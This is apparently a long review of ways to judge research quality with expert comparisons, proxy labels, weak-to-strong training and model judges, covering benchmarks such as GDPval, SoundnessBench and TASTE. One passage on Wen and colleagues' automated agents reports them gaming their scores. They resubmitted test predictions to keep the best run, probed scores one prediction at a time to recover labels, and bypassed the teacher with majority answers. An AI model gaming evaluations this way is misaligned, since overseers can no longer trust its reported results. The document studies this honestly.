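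Other surface features can sway a judge too. Yang and colleagues tried to predict verdicts from features such as word count, sentence length, readability and the number of headings. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a predictor scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.50. The predictions reached 0.67 for the lawyers, 0.57 for GPT-5.4 and 0.75 for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, so the lawyers' verdicts were easier to predict than the larger model's. These results don't prove that the features caused the verdicts, since better documents may also have more headings.

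### Better than the alternative, but good enough?

The largest published use of expert comparison comes from office work rather than research. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers, engineers and journalists. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience based the tasks on their own work, and an average task takes a professional about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared an AI model's work with a professional's, without being told which was which.

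Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took more than an hour on average, while the lawyers took two minutes, which suggests that comparison is quick mainly when graders skim. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 percent of its comparisons.

The experts agreed with each other 71 percent of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one chose a winner and the other called a tie. A model trained to imitate their comparisons agreed with them 66 percent of the time. The agreement expected by chance depends on the model under test. GPT-4o won only 12.5 percent of its comparisons. If we ignore ties, two graders who each picked the human's work at random 87.5 percent of the time would agree 78 percent of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues find higher agreement on weaker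 models, which they attribute to weak models' work being easier to tell from a human's. They also find that their grader, which is based on GPT-5, agrees less with experts on the work of capable OpenAI models, and they don't consider it a full substitute for experts.

The experts may sometimes have guessed which model produced which work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Graders who recognize a model by its style can let their opinion of it affect their judgment, even when its identity is hidden.

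GDPval also shows that a comparison can record the same loss for usable and unusable work. The team took tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the professional and had other experts rate its work on a fixed scale. The most common rating was acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29 percent of the ratings were bad or catastrophic (harmful or dangerously wrong), and in 23 percent the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better.

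A research plan can likewise beat four rivals and still waste a month of work because all five lack a necessary control. A partial remedy is to include a plan of known quality in the comparisons, such as one that experts consider only just worth carrying out. Plans that reliably beat it are then probably good enough. The professional's work has a similar role in GDPval. But someone has to decide where the threshold lies, which takes the kind of absolute judgment that comparison was supposed to avoid. Dev and colleagues point out the more basic limit that sometimes there is no second output to compare with.

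Unlike a verdict on a written criterion, a bare comparison also gives the author of a plan nothing to dispute. Experts can add reasons, and GDPval used theirs to find out why models lost. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they failed to follow instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting. However, the reasons a grader gives for a choice may not be what decided it. They also differ from one grader to the next, so they can't be added up like the points in a rubric.

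### What happened to GDPval as models improved

Models have since overtaken the professionals on this test. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (April 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9 percent of its comparisons, GPT-5.4 83.0 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 80.3 percent. Comparison with the human's work is no longer very informative, because any good model beats or ties it most of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues foresaw this and suggested using stronger models as the baseline instead.

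The testing company Artificial Analysis runs blind comparisons of models on the same tasks, and its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* turns the results into Elo ratings. Elo uses the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Traditional Elo updates the ratings after every match, so the order of the matches can affect the outcome. *Ranking Unraveled*, a study of ranking methods for language models, lists inconsistent rankings among Elo's problems. Fitting all the results at once, as in the example with three plans, removes the effect of match order.

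In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the new GPT-6 Astra was about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. By the Elo formula, Astra would win about 44 percent of their direct comparisons. It also took far fewer turns per task, 24 instead of 45, so its work may have been less thorough. The rating alone doesn't show whether Astra's work was inadequate or just slightly less impressive than Sol's.

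GDPval is still in use, although by October 2026 Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed the company's version of it outside the main index. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (December 2026) reports that larger gains on GDPval go together with faster growth in businesses' use of frontier models. This is some evidence that the comparisons track something customers value, but it is only an association, and OpenAI both created the benchmark and sells the models.

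Artificial Analysis combines comparison with a rubric in AA-Briefcase, a newer benchmark of office work that is part of its main index. It says it uses pass-or-fail criteria to check whether the model followed the instructions, used the correct evidence and reached the right conclusions, and judges rigour and presentation by comparing the work with another model's. This division is sensible because rigour is hard to break down into criteria, and a wrong conclusion should count against a document however well it reads. For open research, though, the rubric could cover only evidence and method.

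## Learning to judge from citations, reviews and weaker supervisors

Expert comparisons are expensive, and each new pair of plans needs its own. A cheaper way to get a judge is to train it on assessments people have already made for other purposes, such as editors' decisions to accept or reject papers, reviewers' scores, and other researchers' citations. Millions of these labels exist, though any one of them is a poor guide to a paper's quality.

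### When many noisy labels are enough

Suppose a paper gets three good-or-bad labels, each with a 70 percent chance of being right. If their errors are independent, all three are right 34.3 percent of the time (0.7³) and exactly two are right 44.1 percent of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority is right 78.4 percent of the time. Training on one label per paper has a similar effect, because a model learns patterns that hold across thousands of papers, and independent errors don't form a pattern.

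The gain disappears if all three labels are wrong about the same 30 percent of papers, because the majority is then right 70 percent of the time, no better than a single label. Real labels probably share some of their errors. Suppose a fifth of papers are weak work on a fashionable topic, and every label wrongly marks them as good. On the other papers, each label is right 87.5 percent of the time, independently. A single label is right 70 percent of the time overall (0.8 × 0.875), as before, but adding more labels helps much less.

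| Number of labels | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, a fifth of papers mislead every label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.7% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 79.9% |
| Very many | almost 100% | 80.0% |

Adding labels can reduce accuracy on some papers. If each label is right about unconventional work only 40 percent of the time, a majority vote of three labels is right 35.2 percent of the time.

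Shared errors are hard to detect without knowing the truth. If two labels agree on 90 percent of papers, both may be about 95 percent accurate, or both may be 70 percent accurate and wrong about mostly the same papers.

Shared error is extreme when all the votes come from one judge. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) had a model judge each mathematical proof up to 64 times. The fraction of wrong proofs it caught rose at first and then levelled off, because extra votes only give a better estimate of that model's usual verdict.

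A proxy label is therefore only as useful as its errors are random, which depends on what it measures besides quality.

### Citations

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained judges to predict which of two papers has more citations. The training data were 720,341 pairs built from 2.1 million preprints, and in each pair one paper had clearly more citations than the other. Both papers in a pair come from the same field and period, since older papers and those in large fields collect more citations whatever their merit. The judge reads the titles and abstracts, writes out some reasoning and picks a paper, and reinforcement learning rewards it for picking correctly.

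The judge saw each of 1,000 pairs in both orders and had to be right both times, so random guessing would score 25 percent. Training raised the score of Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open model, from 69.7 to 82.7 percent. GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, scored 81.6 percent without this training. Some of the gain may come from more consistent answers rather than better judgment. Before training, the smallest model scored 5.3 percent, far below chance, which can happen only if it usually picked a different paper when the order was reversed.

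The trained judge did about as well on papers from 2025, which are more recent than its training pairs. Tong and colleagues also trained a version only on computer science, and in mathematics and physics it improved a bit more than a third as much as the version trained on all fields. So part of what the judge learns is general, but most of it seems to be specific to a field.

Citations depend on many things besides quality, such as a laboratory's fame, a topic's popularity or whether a paper offers a tool that others can use immediately. To check for the first two influences, Tong and colleagues used pairs of papers linked to the same professor and pairs on very similar topics. Training still improved the judges by 8 to 12 percentage points, so they hadn't just learned which groups and subjects attract citations.

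They also tested the judge on review scores and online attention. It picked the paper with the higher review score in 88.5 percent of pairs, and the one with more online attention in 86.3 percent. Tong and colleagues take this as evidence that the judge has learned a general sense of scientific value. But a broad claim or a lively abstract could raise citations, review scores and online attention alike, so a judge that had learned to spot such features would pass all three tests whether or not it could judge scientific value.

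In one published example, the judge correctly predicted that a paper on a training algorithm would gain more citations than one on generating training data. Its explanation was that algorithms stay useful for longer, which is a sensible basis for forecasting citations but not for deciding whether either paper's experiments support its claims. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers are ignored at first, and that titles and abstracts leave out much of what a careful reader would check.

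### Publication decisions

Citations also arrive years after someone has to decide whether an idea is worth pursuing. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) raise this objection in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* and add that citations depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections. They trained judges on editors' decisions instead.

The main test by Gong and colleagues used 120 articles from management journals, each reduced to a short pitch containing only the research question and its theoretical framing. Experts had sorted the journals into four tiers of prestige, and the test included 30 pitches from each tier. The judge had to name the tier from the pitch alone. Gong and colleagues trained the models on 4,479 other pitches, each labelled with its journal's tier, to output the label without any reasoning.

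| Judge | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 25.0% |
| Eleven frontier models, average | 31.1% |
| Journal editors and board members, individual average | 36.2% |
| The same experts, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Best fine-tuned model | 59.2% |

The best judge was a model with only four billion parameters. Fine-tuning also worked in seven other social sciences, where the best model for each field scored from 55.0 percent in public administration to 85.5 percent in psychology. The main training runs for all eight fields cost about $80 in fees and used 72 hours of graphics processor time.

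The 48 weak judges did better by majority vote than individually, as one would expect from combining noisy labels. This result slightly overstates the vote's performance because it leaves out 31 pitches on which the experts tied, and those were probably the hard ones. A panel of 174 junior researchers, with about 21 ratings per pitch, did no better than the experts.

Much of the frontier models' poor performance in this table came from how they used the scale. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87 percent of the pitches in a single tier, and six of the eleven models never used the lowest one. When Gong and colleagues asked which of two pitches came from the better journal, three frontier models were right 74 to 79 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 reached 84.3 percent, up from 76.0 percent before fine-tuning. The frontier models could therefore order pitches fairly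 well, and much of what training taught was where the boundaries between tiers lie. The human experts similarly agreed moderately on which pitches were better but hardly at all on the exact tier.

A journal's tier is also an odd standard of quality. Every pitch came from a published article, so the test contained no rejected work, and a correct answer means only that the judge matched the journal's rank. A judge could do this by recognising the topics and phrasing that top journals favour. Fine-tuning would teach a model which phrasing goes with which tier, so Gong and colleagues are unconvincing when they reply that untrained models would then have done better than chance, since they have presumably read about journal prestige.

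In further tests, they cut the pitches down to brief statements of the idea. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0 to 49.2 percent, but its small version fell from 57.5 to 33.3 percent. Evidently the small model had relied on wording, while the large one had learned something about the ideas. Judges trained on management pitches did much worse in other fields, averaging between 32 and 38 percent, so a large part of what they had learned applied only to management.

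Publishing customs also change over time. A judge trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7 percent on the new pitches, while the same model trained on recent articles scored 58.3 percent. The judge trained on older articles put about 50 percent too many pitches in the top tier, presumably because top journals have become harder to get into.

The most practical finding is that the fine-tuned models were right on average about 95 percent of the time on the tenth of pitches they were most sure of, while the experts' confidence had no clear relation to their accuracy. Gong and colleagues therefore propose using such judges to sort submissions, with human reviewers handling those the judges are unsure about. However, reviewers are known to prefer incremental work, so a judge trained on their decisions may confidently reject a strange but important idea.

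Models can predict publication to some degree without training on past decisions. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) used a prompted model to score finance papers that a conference committee had already selected. Papers scored one standard deviation higher were 44 percent more likely to appear in one of the three leading journals within two years. The base rate was 6.5 percent, so this is an increase of 2.9 percentage points, which would be useful for sorting hundreds of papers but nearly worthless for judging a single paper. Giving the model a guide for referees didn't help.

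### Review scores

Reviewers' scores reflect a paper's quality more directly than its journal's rank does, especially when reviewers rate soundness separately from novelty and presentation. But reviewers usually see a finished paper, while a judge of research plans sees only the plan. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides data on how much this difference matters.

They started from 35,209 submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and kept papers whose reviewers were confident and agreed closely about soundness. A model extracted the hypothesis and planned experiments from each paper, leaving out the results. After papers with middling soundness scores were removed, there were 1,099 proposals, 641 with high scores and 458 with low ones. Twelve machine-learning researchers also judged 327 of the proposals without seeing any results.

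The percentages that Ho and colleagues report imply that the reviewers and these researchers gave the same verdict on 260 of the 327 proposals, a kappa of about 0.53. The researchers rejected 50 of the 119 proposals that reviewers had rated as sound, but accepted only 17 of the 208 rated as unsound. Good results may have reassured the reviewers about a doubtful design, or the full paper may have contained details that the extracted proposal lacked. Either way, a judge trained on review scores would learn to approve some plans that an expert reading only the plan would reject. Only one researcher judged each proposal, so personal strictness may also explain part of the difference.

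Ho and colleagues tested twelve models with instructions alone, without training a judge on these labels. On average, the models approved 74.0 percent of the proposals with low soundness scores. The figure was 64.8 percent for the smaller set under the researchers' labels, so the leniency isn't just an effect of reviewers having seen the results. Telling the models to reject anything not clearly rigorous cut false approvals to 19.9 percent, but it also cut the share of sound proposals they recognised from 91.8 to 36.2 percent.

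The models could spot obvious design flaws. GPT-5.4 approved 77 of 100 sound proposals, but only one of them after Ho and colleagues replaced the experiments with ones that didn't fit the hypothesis. It had more trouble with subtle flaws and with deciding how many flaws are too many. Gong and colleagues' models had a similar problem with tiers, and training on past decisions largely fixed it. Training on soundness scores might fix this problem too, but nobody has tried it on this benchmark.

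### Outcomes and hindsight

Models can also be tested on predicting experimental results, which doesn't rely on the opinions of editors or reviewers. Gong and colleagues describe BrainGPT, a seven-billion-parameter model that other researchers trained further on the neuroscience literature. It predicted the results of studies better than neuroscientists did. Gong and colleagues also cite work in which prompted models predicted the results of social-science experiments with a correlation of about 0.85.

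Choosing experiments takes more than predicting their results, however. An experiment teaches little if everyone can foresee its result, even if it works reliably. A good forecaster could identify such experiments, but it would still need some measure of how much a surprising result would matter. Published results are also a biased sample, because researchers often don't write up failed experiments.

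Later events can also train a judge less directly. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, built a judge for proposals in quantum research. It has a rubric, a set of rules and a memory of past lessons, and is given only information that was available when the researchers made the proposal. When it makes a mistake, a second model with access to the results, citations and follow-up work diagnoses the mistake and revises the rubric, rules or memory. For example, if hindsight shows that a plan's claim to novelty was unfounded, the second model may change the rubric to require stronger evidence of novelty. Fan and colleagues keep a revision only if it reveals no outcomes and improves performance on other proposals.

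With hindsight, a small judge's accuracy on pairs of proposals rose from 53.3 to 66.7 percent, where the judge again had to choose correctly in both orders. The reported scores are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests a test of about 30 pairs and a gain of about four pairs. The answers counted as correct were the majority verdicts of several models that had seen the later evidence, so the test measures how well the judge agrees with those models and doesn't establish that they were right.

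Fan and colleagues mainly aimed to adapt this common judge to individual scientists. Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each compared 15 pairs of proposals for training and ten more for testing. The adapted judge scored 0.693 on a measure that gives more weight to choices the researchers were sure of. The underlying model scored only 0.479 with the same 15 comparisons in its prompt, but the common judge scored 0.680 without any adaptation. The gain of 0.013 from adapting it amounts to about one of the 70 test pairs.

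Averages can hide disagreement. Two of the researchers made opposite choices on the same pairs, so no single judge can match both. In a separate trial, 20 scientists used a system that mixed a personalised ranking of proposals with another ranking, without revealing which was which. Where the rankings differed and one proposal drew more engagement, the personalised ranking won 68 percent of the time. Engagement reflects what a scientist wants to read or pursue, so the proposals' merit remains unknown.

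### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

All these labels come from people, directly or indirectly. In weak-to-strong training, they come from a weaker model. Burns and colleagues supervised GPT-4 with a model about as capable as GPT-2. On 22 standard language tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of a text, plain training on the weak labels typically recovered about half of the performance gap. They then added a term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers:

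loss = (1 − α) × mismatch with the weak label + α × mismatch with the student's own best guess

This loss lets a student keep a confident answer that differs from the label. For the weakest teacher and the strongest student, it raised the median PGR from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. The extra term helped little or did harm when teacher and student were close in ability.

Burns and colleagues got much worse results on the task most like grading, which was predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Plain training recovered only about 10 percent of the gap on this task. For example, if the weak judge were right 60 percent of the time and the ceiling were 70 percent, the student would reach 61 percent. The reason may be that a language model is better at working out what a sentence means than at predicting which reply a group of raters would choose.

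Wen and colleagues' agents, which reached a PGR of 0.97 against the researchers' 0.23, worked on the same kind of task, using a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. One of the agents' more successful methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong and combines that estimate with the student's own prediction.

Suppose the weak label favours reply A and is right 70 percent of the time, while the untrained student gives B an 80 percent chance. By Bayes' rule, the odds that A is better are (0.7 / 0.3) × (0.2 / 0.8) = 0.58, or a probability of 37 percent. The student then trains on this corrected label. Training should improve its judgments, so the method uses them to estimate the errors again and repeats the process.

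The same calculation explains why the method failed when Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production data, where it improved accuracy by half a percentage point, within the noise. The untrained model barely favored one reply over the other in these data. If it gives A and B an equal chance, the odds are just 0.7 / 0.3 and the corrected label is the same as the weak one. Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of eliciting the model's preferences might have helped. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, describes the method tried in production as the most effective, but the research report identifies it as the method with a PGR of 0.78. Nobody has reported how the best method would perform at that scale.

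The best method transferred well to mathematics, with a PGR of 0.94, but less well to programming, with a PGR of 0.47. The second-best method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher in programming, because it relied on the student's own first guesses, which were poor in programming.

Some of the original 0.97 may also come from how the agents received their scores. They could submit predictions for the test set as often as they liked, which let them try many random starting points and keep whichever scored best. Some worked out the correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. In mathematics, one agent ignored the teacher and told the student to choose the most common answer to each problem, which was usually correct. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified hacks of this kind. The tests on new subjects are better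 evidence than the 0.97, and they show a large improvement that depends heavily on the task.

### Methods with no labels for the hard task

Some methods use no supervisor on the hard task. In easy-to-hard generalization, a model trains on easy questions with known answers in the hope that it will apply the same standard to hard ones. In unsupervised elicitation, the model gets no labels, and researchers look for a pattern in its judgments or internal activity that has the properties truth should have. One such method takes two copies of a question, adds "yes" to one and "no" to the other, and searches the model's internal activity for a strong signal that takes opposite values in the two cases.

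Truth isn't the only thing that behaves like this. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested both families of methods under three conditions that real uses are likely to involve:

- The data contain a feature that stands out more than truth. On statements by politicians, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning, although the prompt asked about accuracy.
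- Nearly all the training examples are of one kind. The methods had to pick out malicious sequences of computer commands after training on data in which 50, 99 or 100 percent of the sequences were safe. The unsupervised ones did poorly even with balanced data, and often got worse as malicious examples became rarer.
- Some questions have no correct answer. When the team mixed political opinions with mathematics problems, the methods were often as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics. One of them came to mark every liberal answer as correct.

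Canavan and colleagues also tried combining several signals and combining the two families of methods. Both sometimes helped, but no technique was reliable under all three conditions. They used Llama 3.1 models, which are now old, and tested no weak-to-strong methods, so the results don't directly apply to Burns and colleagues' approach.

All three conditions are common in research. Length and fluency stand out more than soundness, few proposals are excellent, and experts may never agree on which of two questions is more important. The failures would also be hard to notice, because people use these methods when they have no correct labels to check whether a judge has learned to sort by political leaning or length.

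### Filters that save expert time

A learned judge can filter out bad work and leave the final verdict on the rest to experts. Nie and colleagues designed such a filter for proofs. Passing a wrong proof wastes some of an expert's time, but rejecting a correct one may lose a discovery. The filter therefore has to reject as many wrong proofs as possible while rejecting no more than a fixed share of the correct ones, such as 5 percent.

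If p is the share of candidates that are correct, the number of proofs experts must read for each correct one they find is:

reviews = 1 + (1 − p) × (share of wrong proofs passed) / (p × share of correct proofs passed)

With one correct proof in 20 and no filter, experts read 20 proofs for each correct one.

The filter works in two steps. First, a model looks for possible errors in the whole proof, then in smaller and smaller parts of it. This produces many false alarms, so a second model, the validator, decides whether each suspected error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. On research-level problems, the same model was much better at judging one suspected error than a whole proof, with an AUC of 0.90 against 0.68. A rubric criterion has a similar benefit, but here a model writes the criterion after reading the proof.

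The validator can be trained without human verdicts on individual errors. When a proof is known to be correct, every serious error that the first model reports must be a false alarm. For a wrong proof, Nie and colleagues give the untrained validator the reference solution and ask it about each suspected error five times. If it calls the error serious at least three times, they use the error as a positive example; otherwise they discard it. They then use reinforcement learning to train the validator to reach the same verdicts without the reference solution.

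The table shows the share of wrong proofs that gpt-oss-120b, an older open model, rejected when it could reject at most 5 percent of the correct ones. For comparison, the model also judged each whole proof 16 times, and Nie and colleagues rejected a proof if the share of votes against it reached a cut-off that kept to the same limit.

| Problems | Repeated votes on whole proofs | Two-step filter | With trained validator |
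|---|---|---|---|
| University competition (Putnam) | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Competition proofs with expert-marked steps | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| Research level | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

If one in 20 proofs of research-level problems is correct, these figures mean that experts would read about 14 proofs per correct one after voting and between eight and nine with the trained validator. They would still lose 5 percent of the correct proofs. A stricter limit on rejecting correct proofs weakened the trained validator surprisingly little. It removed 57.8 percent of the wrong research-level proofs when it could reject no correct ones, and 62.7 percent when it could reject up to 10 percent of them. The remaining wrong proofs probably contain errors that the first model didn't flag, so the validator couldn't confirm them.

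These limits are somewhat optimistic, because Nie and colleagues chose the rejection cut-off on the same proofs they used for the test. A user with new problems would have to set the cut-off in advance, using a sample of proofs known to be correct, and might reject more correct proofs than planned.

The method has also worked outside benchmarks, with stronger models. It found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI mathematics preprints that the team examined, and experts confirmed the mistakes. It also checked candidate proofs for a system that settled three open conjectures in a branch of number theory and geometry. But the main conclusions of the 11 preprints still held after correction, so a filter that rejected every paper with a real mistake would have rejected all 11. A useful filter therefore depends heavily on how well the validator judges which mistakes are serious.

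That would be harder to teach for experiment plans. A correct proof has no serious errors, so any claim that it has one is a reliable example of a false alarm. But a good plan usually has real weaknesses that its authors accepted to save time or money, so an objection may be true and still not be a reason to reject the plan.

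## The gap between model judges and experts, with and without a rubric

An AI system can fall short of experts as a judge, by preferring different research than they do, or as a researcher, by producing work that doesn't meet their standard. The two gaps are easy to confuse because a model often grades AI-written work, so a judge's mistake can look like a researcher's failure. The TASTE benchmark measures the gap for judges, and *Into the Unknown* measures the gap for researchers.

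### How researchers came to agree on 92 pairs

To build TASTE, Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month fellowship in AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 read each proposal and worked backwards to a question that could have led to it. One question, for example, was what research would help when defences do well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks. The team discarded poor questions, wrote some of its own, and ended up with 45.

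Claude then wrote 80 short proposals for each question, and a series of filters cut these to three. One filter favoured proposals that resembled something in the human-written set. The team thought this raised quality, though it made the proposals less novel. Since one model wrote all 135 final proposals and they all passed the same filters, the differences between them are probably subtle.

Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience graded the proposals, with four graders per question. They scored each proposal from 1 to 5, where 1 meant a typical language model's idea, 3 an idea that a junior research fellow might pitch over lunch, and 5 an idea worthy of a full-time researcher. They also rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. Then they met in pairs, discussed their disagreements for about 12 minutes per question, and revised their scores.

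Before these conversations, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 percent of the time. To see whether discussion helped, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher with the two who had discussed the same proposals in a separate conversation.

| Preferences compared | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 49% |
| Strong confidence only | 59% | 68% |

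Discussion helped only when researchers ended up confident. Averaging a confident researcher's first score with their partner's gave 57 percent, so the benefit came from more than pooling two opinions.

The reasons for disagreement suggest why. Claude Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, sorted 129 disagreements by main cause. In 17 percent, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent, one didn't know of relevant earlier work. A conversation can remove such mistakes, while averaging the two scores only halves them. The largest category, at 23 percent, was different expectations about how well a technique would work or how future AI systems would behave, which often only an experiment could settle.

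For the benchmark, the team kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart after discussion and with strong confidence. They treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team limited each proposal to ten pairs. The final set has 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

Other researchers agreed with the correct answer in 77 percent of the pairs that the team could check. These pairs were much clearer cases than researchers usually face, so the figure doesn't show how often experts agree on proposals in general. It also varied from 70 to 82 percent depending on which pairs the team randomly dropped to meet the ten-appearance limit.

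For many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues compared one researcher's score for the first with another's score for the second. Under this method, a strict grader and a lenient one can seem to disagree even when they would rank the proposals alike. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83 percent.

One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 correct answers in TASTE, so a judge that shared this researcher's tastes would do well on it whether or not those tastes were good.

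### Nineteen models, most of them near chance

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, giving each the rubric that the researchers had used. Each model read two proposals and estimated the probability that a particular researcher had scored the first one higher. The team presented each pair in both orders, with and without the question that had prompted the proposals, and averaged the estimates.

Fable 5 did best, with 60 percent. Kimi K3 had 59 percent, Grok 4.5 had 58, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41. The average was 52 percent.

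These scores look a lot like guessing. Guessing on 92 pairs would give scores with a standard deviation of 5.2 points, and the 19 models' scores have one of 5.1. The best of 19 independent guessers would score about 60 percent on average, which matches the top score, from Fable 5. TASTE therefore can't rank these models, and the top score alone is weak evidence of any skill.

The evidence that more reasoning effort improves accuracy is slightly stronger for Fable 5. Its accuracy rose from 48 percent at low effort to 60 percent at maximum effort. In another test, models scored one proposal at a time, and the team checked whether the scores put the two proposals in each pair in the right order. Fable 5's accuracy again rose with effort, from 46 to 58 percent. No other model improved in both tests. Both tests used the same 92 pairs, though, so they don't independently confirm the improvement.

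Fable 5 did almost as well when scoring single proposals as when comparing two. In *JudgmentBench*, model judges graded legal documents better by comparing them than by using a rubric. The results may differ because the *JudgmentBench* rubrics added up points for separate criteria, whereas Fable 5 gave one overall score.

Newer models haven't closed the gap. When Sarah Wang reran TASTE in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Astra is among the strongest public models, so the ability TASTE measures doesn't seem to improve automatically with general ability. Astra's below-chance score could be bad luck, or the model could have consistent preferences that differ from the researchers'.

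The size of the gap depends on which pairs are included. Four proposals each appear in ten pairs, so how a judge evaluates those four strongly affects its score. On the 52 pairs that include none of them, the researchers' agreement falls to 70 percent and Fable 5's accuracy rises to 62 percent, an eight-point gap that could easily be chance. But the average for all 19 models falls to 44 percent, so the evidence that most models are worse than experts is much stronger than the evidence that the best model is.

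The comparison also favors the experts, since they discussed the proposals with a colleague and the models did not. Without discussion, the researchers were barely better than chance at predicting one another's preferences.

### What 77 percent agreement means

If experts agree on only 77 percent of pairs, some of the labels must be wrong, and even a perfect judge would score less than 100 percent. A simple model shows how much less. Suppose that every pair has a better proposal, that each expert picks it with probability a, and that experts' errors are independent. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong:

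agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Setting this to 0.77 gives a = 0.87, so each expert is right 87 percent of the time and a perfect judge would match the labels equally often.

The same reasoning gives a model's true accuracy, m. A model matches the label if both are right or both are wrong:

observed accuracy = m × a + (1 − m) × (1 − a)

With an observed accuracy of 0.60 and a = 0.87, m is about 0.64. The table shows the same calculation for the smaller set of pairs.

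| Pairs | Experts agree | One expert is right | Fable 5 matches the label | Fable 5 is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 92 | 77% | 87% | 60% | 64% |
| Without the four most frequent proposals | 70% | 82% | 62% | 69% |

The fair comparison is therefore between 60 percent and 77 percent, or between 64 and 87. Comparing 60 with 100 makes the model look worse than it is, because no judge could reach 100 with these labels.

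Another result from Baig and colleagues allows a rough check. On 63 pairs, most of the available comparisons with other researchers supported the label. If the assumptions hold, the label is right on about 98 percent of such pairs (0.87² / 0.77), so a model's score there should be close to its true accuracy. Fable 5 scored 64 percent, as the calculation predicts. On another 16 pairs, most comparisons went against the label. Under the same assumptions, the label is as likely to be wrong as right on these pairs, so any judge should score about 50 percent. Fable 5 scored 56 percent (nine of the 16).

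The assumption that experts are equally accurate is doubtful. The labels come from confident researchers, while the researchers who checked them could have any level of confidence. If the labels are right 95 percent of the time, the checkers need to be right only 80 percent of the time to produce 77 percent agreement. Fable 5's true accuracy would then be 61 percent.

Errors that the experts share would matter more. The ten researchers came from two organisations in the same field, and if they all overrate a technique, a judge that saw its weakness would be marked wrong. The 87 percent is therefore best read as how reliably an expert identifies the proposal that this group would favour.

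The formula gives a = 0.62 for the original agreement of 53 percent. One researcher's quick first reading was therefore about as poor a guide to merit as Fable 5's verdicts are on the filtered pairs. Those pairs are easier, so the similar accuracy doesn't show that the two judge equally well. But a single hurried expert is a weak standard for training or testing a model.

### What the rubric added

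Baig and colleagues also tested the models with no aid, with examples of the researchers' judgments, and with both the examples and the rubric. The examples came from 30 other questions and included the proposals, scores, rankings and comments. The table gives accuracy for the five models the team highlights and the average for all 19.

| Model | No aid | Rubric | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
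| Claude Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 54% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 35% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 49% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% | 53% | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 65% | 66% |
| Average of 19 models | 47% | 52% | 54% | 55% |

The rubric helped 15 of the 19 models, but the average gain was under five points, or about four of the 92 pairs. All the models judged the same pairs, so averaging over them doesn't remove the luck of which pairs are in the benchmark. The result is reasonable evidence that the rubric helps a little, but it is clear that the rubric doesn't bring models up to the researchers' level.

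Examples raised the average slightly more than the rubric did, but Baig and colleagues left them out of the main test. The models' explanations showed them taking shortcuts, such as marking down a new proposal for using artificial data because the researcher had given low scores to other projects that used it. This can predict one person's scores well, especially when 38 labels come from that person, but it may not help to judge research by anyone else's standards.

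For some models, the wording of the prompt mattered about as much as the rubric. When the team asked for each model's own opinion instead of a prediction of a researcher's score, Opus 5 rose from 51 to 62 percent, while Fable 5 stayed at 60 percent.

Human-written rubrics took most judges to about 85 percent in *RubricBench*, but those rubrics listed what a good response to each request had to contain. The TASTE rubric, which had only a small effect, is the same for all 45 questions. It explains the scale, describes the fellowship, and lists which faults matter. For example, a project that repeats published work should lose marks, while a poor choice of dataset is easy to fix and shouldn't count for much. Nothing in the rubric would help a judge see that a particular experiment lacks a necessary control.

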